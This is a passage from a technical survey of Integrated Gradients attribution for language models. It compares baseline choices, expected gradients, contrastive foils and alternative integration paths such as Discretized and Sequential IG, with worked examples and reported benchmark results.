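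Checking that a baseline's output is near zero can't replace that comparison. In BERTAgent, the padding and average baselines gave outputs further from zero than the zero vector did for most input lengths, yet all three did equally well when the researchers removed the top-scored words.

### How much the ranking of words changes

Deletion metrics measure whether one ranking works better than another, but two quite different rankings can get the same result. Nguyen compared the rankings directly, though for a narrower change of baseline than replacing padding with [MASK]. OLMoE generates each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Nguyen computed IG for the generated tokens twice, first using the zero vector as the baseline for all earlier tokens, then using it only for the prompt and keeping the real embeddings of the earlier answer tokens.

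The answer tokens scored zero in the second run because their displacement was zero, but the order of the prompt tokens also changed. The Spearman correlation between the two prompt-token rankings averaged 0.63, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Roughly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens were different. The prompt tokens had the same zero baseline, and therefore the same displacement, in both runs, so the reordering must come from the path, along which the answer fades in during the first run and is fully present throughout the second.

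Explaining the same token's log-probability instead of its logit changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.57. Numerical error may explain part of both changes, because Nguyen also found large completeness gaps in this model.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tests baselines more broadly for images, using 500 photographs and a small classifier. On a test of how well it ranks pixels, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The black baseline, which is the standard choice and the image counterpart of the zero vector, did worst.

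To see how the choice of baseline affects attributions for a particular text model, the user can run IG once more for each extra baseline. If "not" ranks first with the zero, padding and [MASK] baselines, that result doesn't depend on which of the three the user picked. But all three could still mislead in the same way, since each may be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. If the top word changes, the user needs a reason to prefer one baseline before reporting any of the rankings.

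## Should a text be compared with another text, or with many?

Zero, padding and [MASK] vectors are all attempts to represent a missing word. A user who finds none of them convincing can instead compare the text with real texts, either one chosen text or many. The scores then measure what a word contributes relative to the words in the same position in those texts.

### Averaging over many baselines

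Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with a distribution $D$, normally the training data, and averaged the IG scores over it. They call the method expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_k - x'_k)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k} \right].$$

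The formula combines the average over baselines and the integral along the path into one expectation, so random sampling can estimate both. Each draw picks one baseline $x'$ and one position $\alpha$, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by $x_k - x'_k$. One draw gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy, so explaining a text requires many draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 to explain each image. They designed the method mainly for training, where a penalty on the attributions can push a model to rely on fewer features. One draw per example is enough during training because the noise averages out over the examples.

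In software, the same estimator is often called GradientSHAP. The SHAP library's version is named GradientExplainer, and the Captum library's version can also add random noise to the input. The name refers to Shapley values, but with more draws the scores approach averaged IG scores, which equal Shapley values only in special cases such as multilinear functions.

The sentiment model for "not good", $f(a,b) = b - 2ab$, is multilinear. With the empty text, "not", "good" and "not good" as equally likely baselines, the IG scores for ("not", "good") are $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, respectively. Expected gradients averages these scores, giving −0.75 to "not" and −0.25 to "good". A single-draw estimate of the score for "not" has a standard deviation of about 0.88, so the typical error after 100 draws is about 0.09. Ordinary IG from the empty text needs far fewer gradients for the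 same accuracy.

Averaging the scores differs from running IG once from the average embedding. All three sets of baselines below have the same average, $(½, ½)$.

| Equally likely baselines | Average output | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four texts | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| The empty text and "not good" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

A single baseline at $(½, ½)$ gives −0.75 and −0.25, which matches only the first row. In the other rows, the two words either always occur together or never do, and the average embedding loses that information. Words in real texts often depend on each other, so the two procedures will usually give different results.

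### What happens to the axioms

In each row of the table, the scores add up to the output for "not good" minus the average output of the baselines. This is the new form of completeness:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{EG}_k(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\, f(x').$$

Lundstrom and colleagues worked out how the other axioms carry over to many baselines. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance are unchanged. Non-decreasing positivity now requires that the output never decrease on the way from any baseline to the input. Symmetry preservation now also requires that swapping the two features leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. Erion and colleagues omit this condition when they list symmetry, but the axiom fails without it, as in the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(1,0)$.

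Sensitivity(a) becomes weaker when scores are averaged over many baselines. If all the baselines match the input except in the same one coordinate, that coordinate is guaranteed a non-zero score only if the average baseline output differs from the output at the input. Suppose a review consists of the word "fine", which a model rates 0, and the baselines are "superb", rated 1, and "awful", rated −1. "Fine" scores −1 against "superb" and 1 against "awful", so its average score is 0, even though the model's output depends strongly on the word in that position.

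In return, few features score zero merely for matching the baseline, since they would have to match every baseline in a large collection. But the user has to choose a distribution of baselines, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image models, raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline.

When a text is compared with many baselines, the distribution they come from seems to affect the scores. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes random noise around the input as a common choice. In a linear model, this makes every score zero because the noise averages out to zero. If the baselines are training texts instead, each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value in those texts.

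The evidence that averaging improves the scores comes from data other than text. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 measures that keep or remove features in synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, though often by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a very small p-value, but the 18 measures are far from independent because they all use the same dataset. Each measure also replaces hidden features with values derived from the data, much as expected gradients does with missing features.

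A further difficulty with texts is that the fifth word of one review has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, whereas the fifth pixels of two images occupy the same place. Expected gradients compares "not" with whatever is in the same position in the other review, which may be a comma, or padding if that review is shorter. Both ends of each path are real texts, but the points in between blend two unrelated texts word by word.

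### Does the choice of reference texts define the question?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a neutral baseline. A user can also do this by selecting real reviews for which the classifier assigns about equal probability to each class.

The argument for choosing references by their outputs starts from completeness, which means that attributions add up to a difference between outputs. The choice of references therefore determines which difference is explained. Suppose a classifier rates a review as positive. If the references are all the training reviews, the attributions explain why this review was rated above average. With reviews the classifier is undecided about, the attributions explain why it leaned toward "positive" here, and with negative reviews, why it chose "positive" over "negative". On this view, no set of references is wrong in itself, but a given set may not fit what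 the user wants to know.

If the argument is right, changing the references should change the top words sensibly. *IG2* gives an example from TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. One question, from the class "entity", asks for the name of a revolt. Ordinary IG gave the highest scores to "what" and "against". *IG2* used real questions from other classes as references, and almost all of them moved the highest score to "revolt". The exception was a question from the class "description", where the phrase "the name of" separates the two questions. This fits the argument, but it is one question, and *IG2* also changes the path. The comparison also judges the words against human-written grammar rules, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

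The argument doesn't show that a neutral output is enough to define a question. The "not good" model gave different scores for baselines that all had an output of 0, and real reviews have the same ambiguity. A classifier may give a neutral output for "the film lasts two hours" because it contains no opinion, and for "great cast, dull plot" because the praise and criticism cancel. If the second text is the baseline, the scores also include the effect of removing its criticism. A mixture of enthusiastic and scathing reviews can also have a neutral average when none of them is neutral.

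The comparison depends on the full set of references, while their average output determines only the sum of the attributions. A more neutral output also doesn't reliably lead to better scores, as the BERTAgent results showed.

### A pair of sentences

The most specific question comes from a baseline that differs from the text in one respect. Suppose a language model reads "The keys on the table" and prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. Let $f$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and let the baseline be "The key on the table". Let $s$ be 1 if the first noun is plural and 0 if it is singular, let $d$ do the same for the second noun, and suppose that

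$$f(s,d) = -3 + 5s + 2d - 2sd.$$

The output is 2 for the text and −3 for the baseline. The words "the", "on" and "table" have the same embeddings in both, so their displacements and scores are zero. "Keys" gets the entire difference of 5.

But a user could get this number by running the model on both sentences and subtracting. When only one word differs, the word-level IG score is the same as leave-one-out with a replacement word, and the gradients add nothing. They become useful when the texts differ in several places. Comparing "The keys on the tables" with "The key on the table" also gives a total of 5, which IG splits into 4 for "keys" and 1 for "tables". Changing only "tables" back to "table" would leave the output at 2, because the second noun matters in this model only to the extent that the first is singular. "Tables" gets its score from the part of the path where "key" has not yet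 fully become "keys".

IG subtracts embeddings position by position, so the tokens of the two texts must align. If a tokenizer keeps "goose" whole but splits "geese" in two, IG compares every later word with its counterpart's neighbor, and words that the sentences share receive scores unrelated to the change. The simplest solution is to choose pairs with the same number of tokens. If the pair is "was not good" and "was good", the user has to fill the position of "not" in the second text, which brings back the problem of choosing a vector for an absent word.

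Like an unchanged special token, a word shared with the baseline gets a zero even if the model relies on it. For example, if a model rates "The film was not good" lower than the baseline "The film was not bad", "good" gets the whole negative score and "not" gets zero. Yet "good" lowers the rating only because "not" comes before it.

Words that are the same in the text and its baseline score zero, which is sometimes useful. Nguyen considers a model that has just produced the French word "noir" ("black"). The French words before it are also inputs to the model, so they may rightly score high as causes of that token. But those scores don't show which word in the prompt accounts for its meaning. A baseline that replaces "black" with "white" and keeps everything else the same isolates that question, because the earlier French words then score zero.

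Replacement words also keep the baseline closer to ordinary text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used language models to rewrite important words and checked how unusual the results were for the model under study. For models trained to follow instructions, texts with erased, masked or unknown words were out-of-distribution, but the rewritten texts were not. Fine-tuned models were less sensitive to the difference. The rewritten texts were used to test attributions, not as IG baselines, but the same advantage should apply to the baseline end of the path. The points between "key" and "keys" still don't correspond to any word.

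Much of the recent work with such pairs attributes a model's output to components inside the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compute IG between a prompt and its counterfactual, with the difference between two logits as the output. They also use the name "expected gradients" for a version that keeps the pair fixed and samples only the position on the path.

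### Contrasting two outputs

A user can also make the contrast in the output and leave the baseline alone. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) did this for text classifiers, identifying the label that a word supports and the alternative it counts against. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to the choice of the next token. For a target $y_t$ and an alternative $y_f$, which they call the foil, contrastive gradient times input is

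$$\nabla_{x_i}\big( q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x) \big) \cdot x_i ,$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token. They did not test IG, but linearity allows the same subtraction of its scores.

Their example is GPT-2's continuation of "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that is "from", which is followed here by a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" have the same ending, so "from" doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to either of them. When "crying" is the foil, "dog" stands out, and when "walking" is the foil, "stop" does. Subtracting the foil's score from that of "barking" removes the evidence that supports both words equally.

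To test this more widely, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which changing one word makes the grammar wrong, such as "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". They wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice, here "teenagers". They then scored each method by the average of one divided by the rank it gave that word, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
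|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The contrast helped every method, but on GPT-Neo it only raised gradient times input to the level of random scores. Erasure, which zeroes one word's embedding at a time, did better in all four comparisons. The test also assumes that the model uses the word that grammar requires. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive scores had no clear advantage. In those cases, though, a faithful explanation might well point to a different word.

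In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement from the contrast was statistically significant but small.

Both models are old, and both tests used pairs of words picked in advance, whereas in actual use someone has to find a suitable foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for foils in 926 failures of small Qwen3 models at following instructions, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. They used a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation instead of IG, but any method needs a foil for a contrastive explanation. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected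 the error, and required the model to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1. Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% for the multi-step tasks to 41% for mathematics.

When the researchers did find a foil, the word scores often suggested a cause. One prompt included an instruction not to use commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, but clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers judged that word scores alone were enough to explain most of the selected failures outside mathematics. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the layers, and the cause of a wrong digit may lie in the model's calculation rather than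 in any word of the prompt.

### Choosing a comparison

A contrastive target works with any baseline and takes almost no extra computation, because one backward pass can differentiate the difference between two logits. The choice of baseline affects computation more. Expected gradients can use as many gradient evaluations as IG uses on one path and spread them over many texts, but the result is noisier. Running a full path from every reference, as *XU-RS* did, takes much more computation. In training an image network, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per step for expected gradients with 32 references, about 130 times as long as for its own method.

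| Comparison | Question answered | Cost | Distance from real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many training texts | Why does the output differ from the average? | One gradient per draw, with 100 or more draws | Real at both ends, a blend of unrelated sentences in between |
| Texts with a neutral prediction | What tipped the model from undecided? | As above, plus a search for neutral texts | The same, if the neutral texts are real |
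| A minimally different text | What did this change of wording do? | Two forward passes for one changed word, one IG run for several | Real at both ends, with only the changed words blended in between |
| Contrastive target | Why this output and not that one? | Almost nothing beyond the chosen method, plus finding a foil | Depends on the baseline |

A minimal pair and a contrastive target work well together for explaining a choice between two words, such as "is" and "are". The target removes evidence that supports both verbs, and using the other text in the pair as the baseline restricts the explanation to the words that changed. To find which words mattered in a long review, a user would have to write a separate minimal pair for each suspected word and could easily miss others. Expected gradients covers all the words at once, but its advantage over a single baseline still needs testing on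 text.

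## Is a straight line between embeddings the right path?

A baseline fixes where the integration starts, but the scores also depend on the route from there to the text. Take the "not good" model again, $f(a,b) = b - 2ab$, with the empty text as the baseline. Draw the path in a unit square, with the presence of "not" on the horizontal axis and the presence of "good" on the vertical axis. If the path never turns back and $S$ is the area under it, the scores are

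$$A_{\text{not}} = \int -2b\, da = -2S, \qquad A_{\text{good}} = \int (1 - 2a)\, db = 2S - 1 .$$

| Path | $S$ | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not", then "good" | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight line | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| Add "good", then "not" | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Each pair adds up to −1, so completeness doesn't help choose between them. Only the path determines whether "good" counts against the sentiment, in its favor or not at all. The straight line favors neither word, but it passes through inputs that no text could produce.

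### Inputs that correspond to no word

Halfway along the line, the model receives the average of each word's embedding and the baseline vector. Real words are isolated points in embedding space, and in ordinary training the model never receives the points between them as inputs.

These averages can differ greatly from both endpoints. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured them in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions. At each masked position, it averaged the [MASK] embedding with a blend of the embeddings of the four most likely words. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, and at 99.4% of positions their average was shorter than both. IG's path ends at a single word's embedding instead of a blend of four, but the average will also be shorter than both endpoints if they are nearly perpendicular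 and not too different in length.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defends the straight line for another model of this kind, on the grounds that training replaced tokens with [MASK] many times, so the line from [MASK] to a word runs through states that occurred in training. However, training swaps the whole embedding at once, so it covers both ends of the line but not the points between them.

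The model's behavior at those points can change the scores even if the model behaves normally around the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a small bump in a function of two variables around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed point. The bump stayed far from that point, but IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the point. Their own method averages the model's output over a wide range of inputs and gradually narrows the range around the real one. This reduced the effect but did not remove it. They tested the method on images and tables, not on text.

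*Jacobian Scopes* attributes IG's poor results in generative language models to this part of the path. One remedy is to use a path that passes closer to the embeddings of real words.

### Discretized IG

Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized IG in 2021. It builds a separate path for each word, starting from the word and working back to the baseline. Let $w$ be the current position, $w'$ the baseline and $m$ the number of points.

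1. Find the nearest neighbors of every word in the vocabulary, for instance the closest 500.
2. Choose one neighbor of the current word as an anchor. This step is the anchor search.
3. Keep every coordinate of the anchor that lies between $w_j$ and $w'_j$. Replace every other coordinate with $w_j - (w_j - w'_j)/m$, a small step from the current position toward the baseline. This is the monotonize step, and the result is the next point on the path.
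4. Repeat the search from the anchor until the path has $m$ points.
5. Evaluate the gradient at each point, with all the words at the same stage of their paths, and multiply it by the displacement to the next point:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_{ij}} \left( x_{ij}^{k+1} - x_{ij}^{k} \right).$$

There are two rules for choosing the anchor. The greedy rule monotonizes every neighbor and picks the one that moves the least. The max-count rule picks the neighbor with the most coordinates already in the permitted range.

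The two rules can choose different neighbors. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the word is $(10, 10)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, $m = 5$, and the word's neighbors are $(11, 11)$ and $(6, 14)$. Both coordinates of $(11, 11)$ are out of range, so monotonizing changes it to $(8, 8)$, a distance of about 4.2. Only the second coordinate of $(6, 14)$ is out of range, so it becomes $(6, 8)$, a distance of 6. The greedy rule therefore chooses $(11, 11)$, and the max-count rule chooses $(6, 14)$.

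The greedy rule's next point, $(8, 8)$, is also the next point on IG's straight line, because the monotonize step uses the straight-line value for every coordinate where the chosen word doesn't fit. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, hardly any word will fit in all of them, so most points on the path will take some coordinates from a real word and the rest from a straight-line step.

To measure how close a path stays to real words, Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error. It is the average distance from the path's points to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary $V$:

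$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \lVert w^k - v \rVert .$$

The following results are for the Stanford sentiment data (SST-2) with a padding baseline. Lower log-odds are better, and a lower error means the path is closer to real words.

| Model | Log-odds, IG | Log-odds, greedy | Log-odds, max-count | Error, IG | Error, greedy | Error, max-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
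| DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.173 |

On the other two film-review datasets, the better of the two rules also beat IG on log-odds, except with RoBERTa on IMDB. People who ranked the highlighted words in 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred Discretized IG, but their preference measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

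### Does closeness to real words explain the improvement?

The evidence for this is weak. For BERT in the table, the max-count path is much closer to real words than the greedy path, but its log-odds are worse. Over the nine pairings of model and collection, the correlation between log-odds and word-approximation error averages only 0.32. The individual correlations range from −0.68 to 1.00, and each comes from only three values, one for IG and one for each rule.

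Sanyal and Ren also tried choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, this improved the log-odds from IG's −0.446 to −0.834, while the better of the two rules reached −0.878. On Rotten Tomatoes, the log-odds were −0.424 for IG, −0.474 with random anchors and −0.501 with the better rule. Random anchors therefore provided about 90% of the improvement on IMDB and two-thirds on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that being near any word helps. The improvement could equally have little to do with meaning and come from some other property of the path, such as its uneven steps.

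For IG on DistilBERT, the completeness gap fell from 8.1% with 10 points to 0.7% with 300, but for Discretized IG it rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because adding points changes the path instead of dividing it more finely. The remedy is to keep the path fixed and insert midpoints between its points. Three rounds of this reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

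A continuous path between word embeddings must pass through points that are not words. Discretized IG evaluates the gradient at points close to words and jumps from one to the next. Completeness holds for the integral along the whole path, including the jumps. Adding midpoints between these points makes the sum a better estimate of that integral, but it also brings back some of the blends of words that Sanyal and Ren wanted to avoid.

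Sanyal and Ren argue that the path has to be monotone for the sum to approximate the integral. Enguehard points out that the sum also approximates the integral on paths that turn back. Without the monotonize step, every evaluation point could be a real word, and the word-approximation error would be zero. But the step also prevents a word that matches its baseline from receiving a score, which can happen on a path that turns back.

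The monotonize step also depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are largely arbitrary. Rotating all the embeddings leaves IG's word scores unchanged, but it can change which coordinates lie between the word and the baseline, and therefore the path and its word scores.

### Uniform Discretized IG

In Discretized IG, each anchor is a neighbor of the previous one, so the path can veer to one side and then make a long jump to the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to prevent this in 2024 with Uniform Discretized IG. They place evenly spaced points on the straight line, look for an anchor near each point with the greedy or max-count rule, and then monotonize that anchor.

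This reduced the median completeness gap. For BERT, it fell from 44% to 26% on SST-2 and from 110% to 15% on IMDB. For DistilBERT, it fell from 33% to 25% on SST-2 and from 30% to 20% on IMDB. These gaps are still at least three times the 5% limit that Sanyal and Ren used, so completeness holds only loosely for the scores a user would see. Sinha Roy and Kundu also divide the word scores by their norm, after which the scores no longer add up to the change in output even in theory.

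On SST-2 with DistilBERT, they report log-odds of −1.653, compared with −1.229 for Discretized IG. But they also changed the baseline to [MASK], which could by itself explain the improvement.

They also tested a BERT model that answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. Removing the top half of the tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.742 for the start position, against 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for Discretized IG. For the end position, the figures were 0.751, 0.738 and 0.735. Discretized IG was worse than IG on sufficiency too, so its advantage on film reviews did not extend to this task.

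### Sequential IG

Even if every point on the path were a real word, the words might not make sense together. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), a paper on genetic data, notes that Discretized IG keeps each position valid on its own. Enguehard had raised the underlying objection in 2023, that when all the words change at once, the sentences along the path can mean something quite different from the original.

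Enguehard's solution, Sequential IG (SIG), moves one word and leaves the others as they are. Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the text with [MASK] in place of word $i$ and no other change. The score for dimension $j$ of that word is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha .$$

The procedure restarts from a new baseline for each word. Enguehard then adds up the attributions across each word's embedding dimensions and divides all the word scores by the same norm.

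The next table shows results for DistilBERT on SST-2. The log-odds test seems to have changed with the baseline, so its figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Log-odds, padding | Log-odds, [MASK] | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.954 | −1.96 | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | −1.222 | −1.69 | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| SIG | −1.993 | −2.02 | 0.466 | 0.473 |

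Discretized IG beats IG with a padding baseline but loses to it with a [MASK] baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to real words is what matters. SIG comes first in every column. With padding, its comprehensiveness was higher than IG's in all nine pairings of model and dataset, often by a wide margin. With [MASK], it was higher in seven of the nine, and the differences were mostly small.

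### A SIG score is a leave-one-out score

On the path for word $i$, only that word's dimensions change. Adding up their scores therefore gives the entire change in the output along the path:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^i).$$

Enguehard states this result as a form of completeness for single words. The right-hand side is the model's output for the text minus its output with word $i$ masked, which is the leave-one-out score with [MASK] as the replacement. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order or signs, so SIG and leave-one-out rank the words identically, apart from numerical integration errors.

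SIG therefore does a lot of unnecessary computation. A sentence of 25 words with 50 steps per word takes 1,250 forward passes and 1,250 backward passes, whereas leave-one-out takes 26 forward passes and has no integration error. SIG took about five days to process 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, leave-one-out would have taken roughly an hour. Enguehard recommends using fewer steps for long texts, but going from 50 steps to 10 lowered comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 from 0.392 to 0.373. That loss is avoidable because the exact score needs no steps. The integral is useful only for scoring single embedding dimensions.

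The interpolated sentences have no effect on SIG's word scores, because everything between the two ends of the path cancels out. The experiment therefore does not support Enguehard's conclusion that good explanations depend on keeping those sentences close to the original in meaning. Given the equivalence, it shows that leave-one-out, which Enguehard did not test separately, would beat IG and Discretized IG in most of these comparisons. Tests that mask the top-scored words may also favor a score that measures the effect of masking.

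Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the same advantage with BERTAgent, their model for rating agency. They used a zero baseline, so their SIG scores amount to leave-one-out with a zero vector. SIG did better than IG only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. SIG took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for IG. They left Discretized IG out of the comparison because of its computational demands and because it had not consistently improved results on RoBERTa, the model underlying BERTAgent.

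One reason SIG did no better on the longer texts may be that they are more likely to contain redundant evidence. Suppose either of two words is enough to make a review positive, as in $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so SIG gives both words a score of 0, while IG gives each ½. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because SIG beat IG for most of Enguehard's models on the long IMDB reviews.

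### Adding the words in order

In the "not good" model, SIG gives −2 to "not" and −1 to "good". These add up to −3, although the output changed by only −1. The scores match those of gradient times input because this model's output changes at a constant rate as a single word moves from the baseline to its embedding. The discrepancy is not a numerical error, so more steps would not help. For BERT on SST-2, Enguehard reports a completeness gap of 4.82 for SIG with 50 steps and 4.93 with 10, compared with 0.30 for IG with 50.

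A single path that adds the words one at a time would restore completeness. By the same calculation as for SIG, each word's score is the output just after it is added minus the output just before. These differences sum to the total change in output, and they depend only on texts made of whole words and baseline tokens. Models that agree on all such texts therefore get the same scores, which is not true of IG. Texts midway along the path contain many masks and may still be out-of-distribution, but they contain no blends of two tokens.

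But the scores depend on the order in which the words are added, as they did for "not good". SIG scores each word as if it were added last, so its scores don't sum to the change in the model's output. Averaging over all the orders gives the Shapley value, here $(-1, 0)$. Anyone who rejects IG because its path passes through points that aren't words therefore has a reason to use Shapley values instead of another curve through embedding space.

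*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* also uses intermediate inputs that are valid as a whole, since its path passes through genotypes that occur among the people under study. A text version would need a chain of real texts from the baseline to the input. This would be hard to build for a long review, because few texts in any collection closely resemble it.

### Paths from image models

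Image researchers have often bent the path for a different reason, to reduce noise. IG can give high scores to scattered pixels that have nothing to do with the object in the picture.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) use the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, they move only the features with the smallest gradients, typically the lowest 10%, and leave the others for later. For one ImageNet network, this raised a measure of how well the attributions located the labeled object from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans, the same measure fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but it rose to 0.863 when they made the path return to the straight line at 20 points. They left text for future work.

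The "not good" model suggests that the idea may not suit text. The gradient for "not" is zero while "good" is absent, so a version that moves one word at a time would bring in "not" first. Assuming it continues with "not" at the halfway point, where both gradients are zero, "not" scores 0 and "good" scores −1. A negation has little effect until the word it negates is present, so a rule that starts with the smallest gradients may bring it in too early to get any credit.

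Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for geodesics, paths that avoid regions with large gradients as far as possible. They tested these paths on photographs and a synthetic dataset. They also propose an axiom that the absolute scores must add up to the absolute change in the output, and offer a proof that only geodesics satisfy it. The linear model $f = 3a - 2b$ is a counterexample. Every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives scores of 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The axiom would also be a strange requirement for text, because a review that mixes praise and criticism should have scores of both signs.

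*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tests one of these image methods on text. The method splits the difference between input and baseline into components and adds the largest first. A setting controls how strictly it follows this order, and so how far the path departs from the straight line. On a test that inserts and deletes top-scored features, where higher is better, DistilBERT on SST-2 scored 0.214 with the strictest ordering, 0.271 with an almost straight path and 0.272 with ordinary IG. The strictest ordering was also worse than IG for BERT-base on both SST-2 and IMDB. It was better only for BERT-large on IMDB, where gradient times input beat both. The largest components of a photograph tend to capture its overall shapes, but those of a text's embeddings need not capture its general meaning.

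### Keeping the line but changing the weights

The points farthest from the real text could also simply count for less. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over many baselines that all lie on the original line. A baseline contributes gradients only from its own position onward, so a point at position $\alpha$ counts in proportion to the share $G(\alpha)$ of baselines that come before it:

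$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

With evenly spread baselines, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, and the scores are −⅔ for "not" and −⅙ for "good". They add up to −⅚, which is the output for the text minus the average output along the line. Blends near the original baseline now have little influence, but a user has to accept that average as the point of comparison.

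*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* moves the line to a layer inside the model, where it runs from the activations without the prompt to the activations with the prompt. The model produces the activations at both ends, but not necessarily the ones in between.

### Which axioms the variants keep

All of these variants satisfy the implementation invariance and dummy axioms because they use only the function's gradients or outputs. They differ in whether they satisfy completeness and linearity, and in whether their word scores depend on blends of words and baselines.

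| Method | Do the word scores add up to the change in output? | Linear? | Do blends affect the word scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretized IG | Yes, for the exact integral | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform Discretized IG | Yes, before normalization | Yes, before normalization | Yes |
| SIG | No | Yes, before normalization | No |
| One word after another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
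| Path-Sampled IG | No, unless the average output along the line equals the baseline output | Yes | Yes |
| Guided and geodesic paths | Yes | No | Yes |

Guided and geodesic paths depend on the function being explained, so their attributions don't satisfy linearity. A user therefore can't explain why a model preferred one class to another by subtracting one class's attribution scores from the other's, and has to compute a new path for the difference between the logits.

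Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies symmetry. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems for IG, which concern paths that stay the same for every function. Discretized IG can break symmetry between embedding dimensions, because an anchor may have different values in two dimensions that are equal at both ends of the path. Two occurrences of the same word still follow the same path, so they get equal scores if the model treats them interchangeably.

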